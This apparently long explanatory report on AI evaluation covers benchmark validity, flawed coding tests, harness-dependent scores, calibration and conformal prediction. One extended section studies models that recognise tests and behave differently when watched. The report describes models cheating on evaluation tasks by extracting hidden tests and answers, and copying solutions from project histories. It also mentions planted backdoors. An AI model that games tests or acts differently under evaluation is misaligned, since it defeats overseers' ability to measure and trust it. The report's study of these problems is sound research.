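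For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how well they meet such standards. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested terms such as "harmlessness", which has no agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

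The review gives examples of how a score can mislead. Mathematics exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on one does not predict performance with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a specific format, and a model that knows the answer can fail by getting the format wrong. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, which CheckList's invariance tests look for, so Bean and colleagues recommend asking the same question in several ways.

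They also consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, despite contamination. But its creators also presented it as a test of reasoning, and its problems mix reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic. A good GSM8K score is better evidence that a model can solve similar word problems than that it can check a legal argument.

The percentages are approximate because the experts often had to make judgement calls. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers no papers after 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of those that developers now cite most.

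### Correct code that fails and poor code that passes

Programming seems easy to test, since anyone can run the code. SWE-bench Verified tests it with 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. The change is accepted if it passes a set of hidden tests, mostly taken from the change that human programmers originally made.

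OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests called a function whose name was not in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

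That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem as described, but could not guess the hidden requirements, would score around 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Near this ceiling, a higher score may reflect leaked answers rather than skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning referred to later release notes for the software.

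OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27%) to be broken, and human engineers put the number at 249 (34%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That range is lower than OpenAI's figures, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

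The best score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 passes. Even if the best model solved every sound task, at least 56 of its passes must have been on tasks that the automated count classed as broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Models can also pass without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

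OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly correct code that the tests reject. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for the opposite error in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's projects without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one.

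The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

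Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Bad writing should matter to a company that has to maintain the code for years, but it need not matter to a user whose contract is only "fix this bug". The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

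In a small check of rejected code, METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid changes for only one of 27 problems. This need not conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing and checked whether their tests could reject correct code. METR checked whether particular rejected changes were valid, and a flawed test can still reject bad code.

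### How to score cheating

Scoring becomes harder still when a model finds a way round the task. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

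The estimate depends enormously on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For a customer who wants the job done as instructed, a cheating attempt is a failure. But someone who wants to know the most the model could do, perhaps to judge how dangerous it is, can't count it as one, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids counting them as either successes or failures, but it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts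 and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might change a model's result.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. A program called a harness sends each state of the game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

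GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different amounts of reasoning, but the gap is large at every reasoning setting. With reasoning off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in one of the company's earlier models.

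Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they support different conclusions. A buyer choosing between companies' models should compare Standard scores, which were measured under the same conditions. A buyer who will run Astra with OpenAI's features switched on will find the Provider Adapter score more useful, but one whose software discards the hidden reasoning after each step should expect a result closer to the lower score. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score leads to mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

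Even the higher score doesn't show whether Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do. A near-perfect score is therefore good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of such games, but much weaker evidence that it could learn a job where the goals are unclear and the rules keep changing.

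## Systems that behave differently when tested

The clinic's fourth inference is that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. A mole classifier receives only a photograph, but a language model receives a written description of a whole situation, which can include signs that the situation is a test.

Suppose the clinic is also considering an AI assistant to tidy its patient records, provided it asks before deleting anything. The assistant asks 99% of the time when patients' names look invented and 80% of the time when they look real. To protect patients' privacy, the company used invented names in all its tests. On 1,000 test cases the assistant will score about 99%, with a bell-curve margin of 0.6 points. Testing on 100,000 cases shrinks the margin to 0.06 points, but the score stays near 99%, even though the assistant will ask only 80% of the time at the clinic, where the names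 look real.

More generally, let q be the share of test cases that contain the cue and r the share of real cases that do. If the system behaves well in a share $a_1$ of cases with the cue and $a_0$ of cases without it, the expected test score minus the performance in use is

$$[q a_1+(1-q)a_0]-[r a_1+(1-r)a_0]=(q-r)(a_1-a_0)$$

The gap between test performance and real performance does not depend on the number of test cases. The factor $q-r$ measures how well the cue separates tests from real use, and $a_1-a_0$ measures how much the behaviour depends on the cue. If either is zero, there is no gap. In the example they are 1 and 0.19, so the test overstates performance by 19 percentage points.

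In ordinary distribution shift, the new cases are harder or of a different kind. Here the invented records could match the real ones in every respect a doctor would think relevant, and the right behaviour is the same for both. Someone who compared the two sets for difficulty and variety would find nothing wrong. Reweighting the test cases can't help either, because they all contain the cue.

Volkswagen provides a precedent outside AI. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Testing more cars in the laboratory would have given the same good result. The deception came to light after researchers drove some of the cars on ordinary roads while carrying measuring equipment.

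### Recognising a test

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes three claims about language models that people often conflate: that a model can recognise a test, that it states this in its output, and that it behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness, and usually measure it by giving a model the transcript of an interaction and asking whether it came from a test.

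Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for this in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the AUROC for nine leading models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task with tools. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They assembled 20 questions, such as whether the interaction was meant to get something done or to measure the model. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the combination of up to five questions that best distinguished tests from real use. A transcript's rating was the share of those questions to which the model answered "test". The AUROCs of 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model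 from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These figures may be slightly too high, since they seem to include the transcripts used to choose the questions.

The source of the real transcripts also affects the result. Every model that judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 rated them as more realistic than those written by other models. Overall, the model in the transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings.

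Some models may recognise the format of a test rather than its purpose. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models with public weights, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.71 on chat transcripts. They then varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best AUROC fell to 0.62, and a model from Google's Gemma family dropped from 0.68 to 0.51. "Awareness" therefore overstates what some models have, but this does little to make the tests more reliable, because a format found in tests but not in real conversations can serve as the cue in the formula, whatever the model understands by it.

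Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found a much sharper separation at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, probably because few users write the exam-style questions common in tests. If the same signs influenced the model's behaviour when it wasn't asked to classify transcripts, q − r would be about 0.94.

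A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their measure as an upper bound on recognition in practice. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

### Saying so

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps sometimes include a remark that the situation looks like a test. Such remarks are easy to count, but they miss much of the recognition. Williams and colleagues measured both for GPT-5.2:

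| Transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming against developers or users | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

A low count of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognise the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, is quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It reported an improvement in this count over the previous model, but also evidence that the new model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In 2026 Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card* reports that two of Anthropic's measures gave conflicting results for Claude Opus 4.8.

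Some evaluators have withheld results because of these remarks. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including an opportunity for blackmail, because it did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model for a similar reason. The paper also notes that the International AI Safety Report lists evaluation awareness as a key development of the past year.

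### Acting on it

The simplest way to test whether a model behaves differently when watched is to tell it that someone may be watching. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports on an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas under a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. Mentioning possible monitoring in the prompt changed how often they followed the rule by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model. An experiment like this estimates $a_1-a_0$ but not $q-r$, because the researchers supply the cue themselves.

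Nayan and colleagues' results show why such experiments need a second comparison. They gave 35 models harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it instead added that the situation was real. Perhaps any remark of this sort makes models more cautious. The first two figures alone would have suggested that models behave better when they expect to be graded.

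Other studies have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. Robot-control tests in *SayDo* (2026) gave ambiguous evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which its reasoning mentioned a suspected test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous runs. Suspecting a test may have made the model more cautious, or the most obvious dangers may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one run, the model noted that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a simulated test, guessed that it was meant to do the task anyway, and did it.

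Comparing tests with real use is more informative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task, both in a safety test and in similar situations from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 points, so the test made them look less safe than they were.

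The models remarked that they were in a test in 57–84% of test runs and 5–24% of real ones, but their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. They succeeded in 61% of runs when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Confusing cases could have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right objective raised their success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly argues against relying on a single overall rate of awareness, because different beliefs about a test go with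 different behaviour.

A newer model may be more sensitive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without the statement and 53% with it. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. Because the statement hints at the test's objective, the result is also compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

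### Test cases drawn from real use

A tester who cannot stop a system from responding to a cue can still try to remove the cue, which makes q equal to r. Williams and colleagues do this by replaying real conversations:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
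3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated grader counts several kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates serve as forecasts.
5. After the new model's release, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same percentage as for real conversations. The forecasts are a better check, because similar percentages don't prove that a model couldn't tell the two apart. When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

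The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to technical differences between the replay and the live product. They calculate that without these differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

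Agentic work is harder to replay, because the new model may open a file or contact a server that the old one never used. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, almost the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original code and records of past responses. A stronger judge might do better. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that an environment which seems realistic to one generation of models can be recognisable as artificial to the next.

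Outside evaluators seldom have access to a company's recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replayed conversations also contain few extreme situations like those in the Haiku tests, so evaluators still have to invent cases to test those situations.

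Hsu and Arnesen's approach can reveal a gap even when the test is unrealistic, just as road measurements did for Volkswagen. But it requires records of real use and someone to judge which real situations match the test. The gap also varied so much among the six models that a correction measured on one could be badly wrong for another.

### Evidence from inside the model

Someone with access to a model's internals can look there for the effect of a cue. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal values between the paired prompts to get a direction that separates the two kinds. A new prompt's position along this direction distinguished real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model,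 at the layer where it worked best. But it barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with rank correlations below 0.19.

Researchers can also adjust these internal values while the model runs, a technique called steering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By steering it, they made it behave in the test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had created the difference. With an ordinary model, a tester doesn't know what behaviour to expect. Strong steering can also damage the model, and one of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty responses at some settings.

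Nayan and colleagues compared measures of recognition, behaviour and internal signals across models, and found that only one of 15 correlations was significant. A tester therefore can't assume that a model with a weak internal signal will behave the same way in tests and in use.

Evidence of this kind is not purely extrinsic, because it gives a user partial knowledge of how the system works. Learning that a model's behaviour does not depend on signs of a test is like learning that a text classifier ignores commas. The clinic usually can't get this evidence for a commercial language model, because the developer keeps the internals private.

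Tests of behaviour also have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a fault that no efficient test of its behaviour can detect. The proof gives no reason to expect such faults in an honestly trained model. But it covers classifiers, so even for the mole program, the clinic has to assume that nobody tampered with the training.

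## What an average score says about a single case

Suppose the classifier is right on 94% of this clinic's moles. A patient told that her mole is benign will want to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, but she can't work that out from the average. The classifier could be 94% accurate on every kind of mole, or 99% accurate on seven moles in eight and 60% accurate on the rest.

In a loan example from Jacovi and colleagues, a program is right 50% of the time on average, but 80% of the time for one group of applicants and 20% for the other. A loan officer who knows this can follow the program's answers for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and be right 80% of the time. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would also average 50%, but the officer couldn't predict its next mistake even if he knew every past result.

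In the original example, an explanation of the model reveals the pattern. A tester can also find it from the model's behaviour alone by scoring the groups separately, but only if they think to divide the applicants this way. With 500 test cases in each group, the bell-curve margins of error around 80% and 20% are about 3.5 points, so the difference would be clear.

### The reference class problem

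Suppose the mole classifier is wrong about 3% of moles on arms, 6% of moles on patients over 70, and 15% of moles on dark skin. A 75-year-old with dark skin and a mole on her arm belongs to all three groups, and each group's error rate gives a different estimate of how likely the classifier is to be wrong about her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces it to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach.

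Looking only at patients who share more of her features leaves fewer results from which to estimate the program's accuracy. If each added feature halves the group, the company's 2,000 photographs shrink to about eight after eight features. Even if the program got all eight right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 68% to 100%. If every feature had to match, the group would contain only her, and there would be no earlier results to use.

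Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, an example Höltgen (2026) discusses in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. The number presumably came from statistics about women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted women into different categories could have given her a different number. Höltgen argues that every probability depends on such a choice of what to consider. If he is right, there is no single true chance of error for the clinic to discover, but it can still ask for estimates that match the error rates among the patients it treats.

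### Calibration and multicalibration

Many classifiers give a probability as well as an answer. Let p(X) be the predicted risk that mole X is cancerous, and let Y be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The predictions are calibrated if, for every value v that the program gives,

$$P(Y=1 \mid p(X)=v)=v$$

Of the moles with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, 20% should turn out to be cancerous.

Höltgen uses a broader definition, in which predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur. With calibrated predictions, the clinic knows how many patients have cancer but not which ones, and often that is enough to make a decision. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 2%, so that 20 of them have cancer, and the clinic considers a missed cancer as bad as 100 needless biopsies. Testing everyone would mean 980 needless biopsies, while testing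 no one would miss 20 cancers, which is as bad as 2,000 needless biopsies. The clinic should therefore test everyone, and it can decide this without knowing which 20 patients have cancer.

Höltgen proves more generally that choosing the option with the highest expected benefit produces the best total result, provided that the predictions are calibrated on each set of outcomes that matter equally. If some of the 20 cancers were far more dangerous than others, the clinic would also need to know how many of the more dangerous ones there were.

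Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 5% of the clinic's moles are cancerous, a program that gives every mole a risk of 5% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish cancerous moles from benign ones. A calibrated program can also be wrong about whole groups. Suppose it gives 1,000 moles a risk of 10%, and 100 of them are cancerous. If 36 of the 600 moles on light skin are cancerous and 64 of the 400 on dark skin are, the real rates are 6% and 16%.

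Multicalibration rules this out for any group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap. For every group S on the list and every value v, it requires that

$$P(Y=1 \mid p(X)=v,\ X\in S)=v$$

at least to within a small tolerance. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains why groups are the right place to test a predictor. Nobody can measure one person's probability, but anyone with enough data can measure the average in a large group, and a predictor that implies a different average must be wrong.

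The 75-year-old patient would then get one probability that is consistent with the records of all her listed groups. This eases the reference class problem but doesn't solve it. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) points out that, with limited data, several predictors can be multicalibrated and still give the same person different probabilities.

Two calibrated predictors can disagree about the same patient. Suppose one program uses only age, and gives patients under 60 a 5% risk of cancer and everyone else 15%. Another uses only the mole's location, and gives moles on the back 15% and all others 5%. Both can be calibrated, yet a 40-year-old with a mole on her back gets 5% from the first and 15% from the second. If the clinic has many patients like her, it can count the cancers among them and reject at least one of the programs, but it can't do this for features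 that nobody has recorded.

For language models, even the definition of calibration is unsettled. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists efficient and meaningful notions of calibration for more than two classes, and for generated output, among the open questions.

### Conformal prediction

A program can also express uncertainty by giving a range. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug should lower her blood pressure. Split conformal prediction can turn the single prediction of any program into a range that contains the true result with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

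1. The developer trains the program and then sets it aside, unchanged.
2. The tester runs it on 999 other patients whose results are known. Each patient's score is the size of the program's error, in either direction.
3. The tester sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 6 points of blood pressure.
4. For a new patient, the tester reports the program's prediction plus or minus the threshold. If the program predicts a fall of 12 points, the range is 6 to 18.

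The only assumption is that the 999 patients and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 could have arrived is equally likely. I.i.d. cases meet this condition. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, if we ignore ties. It exceeds the threshold, the 900th smallest of the other 999 scores, exactly when at least 900 of them are smaller, which means its rank is 901 or higher. The range therefore contains the true result with probability 900/1,000, or exactly 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

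With n cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. With eight cases and a 90% target, k is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to give an infinitely wide range.

The proof doesn't depend on how the program works or how good it is. A bad program makes large errors, which lead to a high threshold and wide ranges. The trust is therefore fully extrinsic, and like other extrinsic trust, it fails if the new patients differ from the 999. The 90% is an average over the tester's possible choices of 999 patients. If the patients are i.i.d., the true figure for a particular choice will usually lie between about 88% and 92%.

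Each range is for one patient, but the 90% is an average over many patients. The average would be 90% if the ranges contained the true result for everyone in a group making up 80% of patients and for only half of the other 20%, since 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Barber and colleagues describe a method whose ranges contain the true result for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. The rate for older patients is above 95%, which raises the average but doesn't make the ranges for younger patients any more reliable.

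### Why no method can promise this to every individual

A patient would like conditional coverage, which is a 90% chance of a correct range for people with exactly her measurements. But a method can achieve this without giving any information about her result. It can give nine patients in ten, chosen at random, a range that includes every possible result, and give the tenth an empty range. Every patient then has a 90% chance of a correct range.

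Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, there is essentially nothing better. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a patient whose exact measurements practically never recur, and any method that gives her a range.
2. Imagine a second drug with the same effects as the first, except on patients extremely similar to her. They are so rare that a sample of 999 would almost never include one. For them, the change in blood pressure is equally likely to be anything between −M and M, where M is enormous.
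3. The test results for the two drugs would almost always look the same, so the method would give her the same range for both.
4. To be right 90% of the time with the second drug, her range must on average cover at least 90% of the distance from −M to M. Since M can be as large as we like, the range must be infinitely wide on average.

Blood pressure can't change without limit, but the same reasoning applies to a mole classifier that gives a set of possible diagnoses. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so for every photograph, each of the two diagnoses would have to be in the set at least 90% of the time, and both would be in it together at least 80% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still counts the result among the fundamental limits of inference without assumptions about the distribution.

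Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of patients. One easy way is to aim for 98% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one fifth of the patients, that fifth would have a miss rate of at most 10%. But this requires much wider ranges, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method that meets the guarantee can give substantially narrower ones. The difficulty is that the guarantee must hold for every group of that size, including groups that nobody could describe.

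A tester can give useful guarantees for groups listed in advance. One method finds a threshold for each listed group with enough cases, then gives a patient the highest threshold among the groups she belongs to. This is a cautious answer to the reference class problem because it uses the least favourable group. The method gives sensible ranges if the list's complexity, measured by its VC dimension, is low enough for the number of test cases. If the list is too rich, useful guarantees are again impossible.

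The other option is to assume that similar patients respond similarly. With enough data, ranges can then approach the right coverage for each individual. A doctor may have good medical reasons to assume this about a drug. The assumption is harder to defend for a neural network's errors, because changes to the input that are too small to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Declining to answer

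Abstaining can help even when the new cases resemble the test cases. If the clinic's classifier could identify the one mole in eight on which it is only 60% accurate and leave those to a doctor, its remaining answers would be 99% accurate. Its confidence estimates will be less reliable than that. If it referred 70% of the hard moles and 5% of the easy ones to a doctor, its remaining answers would be about 97% accurate, and doctors would have to examine 13% of all moles.

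Conformal prediction grew out of a similar idea. *Inaugural Lecture Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025), an annotated version of a 1996 lecture, describes a rule for a support vector machine, a type of program that draws a boundary between two classes. Only a few training examples, the support vectors, determine where the boundary lies.

To classify a new example as black or white, the rule trains the program twice, once with the example labelled black and once with it labelled white. Suppose the example becomes a support vector only when labelled black, and that training run has 40 support vectors among 1,000 examples. A typical example has only a 4% chance of being a support vector, so black seems the wrong label, and the rule predicts white with 96% confidence. If the example is a support vector under both labels and both runs have the same number of support vectors, the rule makes no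 prediction.

Gammerman calls this transduction, an inference from particular past cases to a particular new case without first forming a general rule. The justification still comes from how often typical examples behave a certain way, so the confidence is not a guarantee about the single case.

A conformal version of the mole classifier would abstain by returning both diagnoses. Even with 90% coverage, fewer than 90% of its definite answers may be right. If it returns both diagnoses for 500 of 1,000 moles, all 500 of those sets contain the right one. It can then be wrong about 100 of the other 500 and still reach 90% coverage, although only 80% of its definite answers are correct. The clinic should therefore ask how accurate the program is when it gives a single diagnosis.

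Trust is still extrinsic when the program can abstain, because the company can test the program and its rule for abstaining together, as one system, on held-out cases. Abstention depends on the program tending to be uncertain when it is wrong. But a classifier that relies on ink marks could be very confident that an unmarked melanoma is benign.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest. That average doesn't distinguish the model's chances on an easy problem from its chances on a hard one. Another program can estimate in advance whether a model will succeed on a particular problem.

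"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" introduces 18 scales for how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other people's beliefs. Most questions fall between 0 (no demand) and 5. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

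Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they trained a simple program called an assessor to predict success from the 19 numbers alone. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between predicted and actual success rates. Both columns are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration gap |
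|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

The AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks questions by their chance of success, not how many of its predictions were right. A user who knows only the average score must assign every question the same chance of success, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A large language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions did as well as the assessor on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

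In effect, the assessor's reference class for each question is the set of questions with similar demands. Its use therefore rests on two assumptions, that the scales cover what matters for success and that the relation between demands and success carries over to new tasks. The figures for unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that these assumptions hold only partly. The drop was largest for reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11, and Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the weakness to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. The models they tested are now old, so anyone using a current model would need a new assessor and probably harder questions.

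Zhou and colleagues also use the scales to explain failures. If a question requires level 4 of some ability and the model's level is 2, the model will probably fail for that reason. A model's level on a scale is roughly the point at which it succeeds half the time. Trust based on that level is extrinsic rather than intrinsic, because the level summarises the model's behaviour without describing how it reasons.

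### Answers that come with a proof

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he wants to know whether this answer is right. The paper proposes that the model also prove that its answer is correct to a verifier, a simple and efficient checking program that a person has written.

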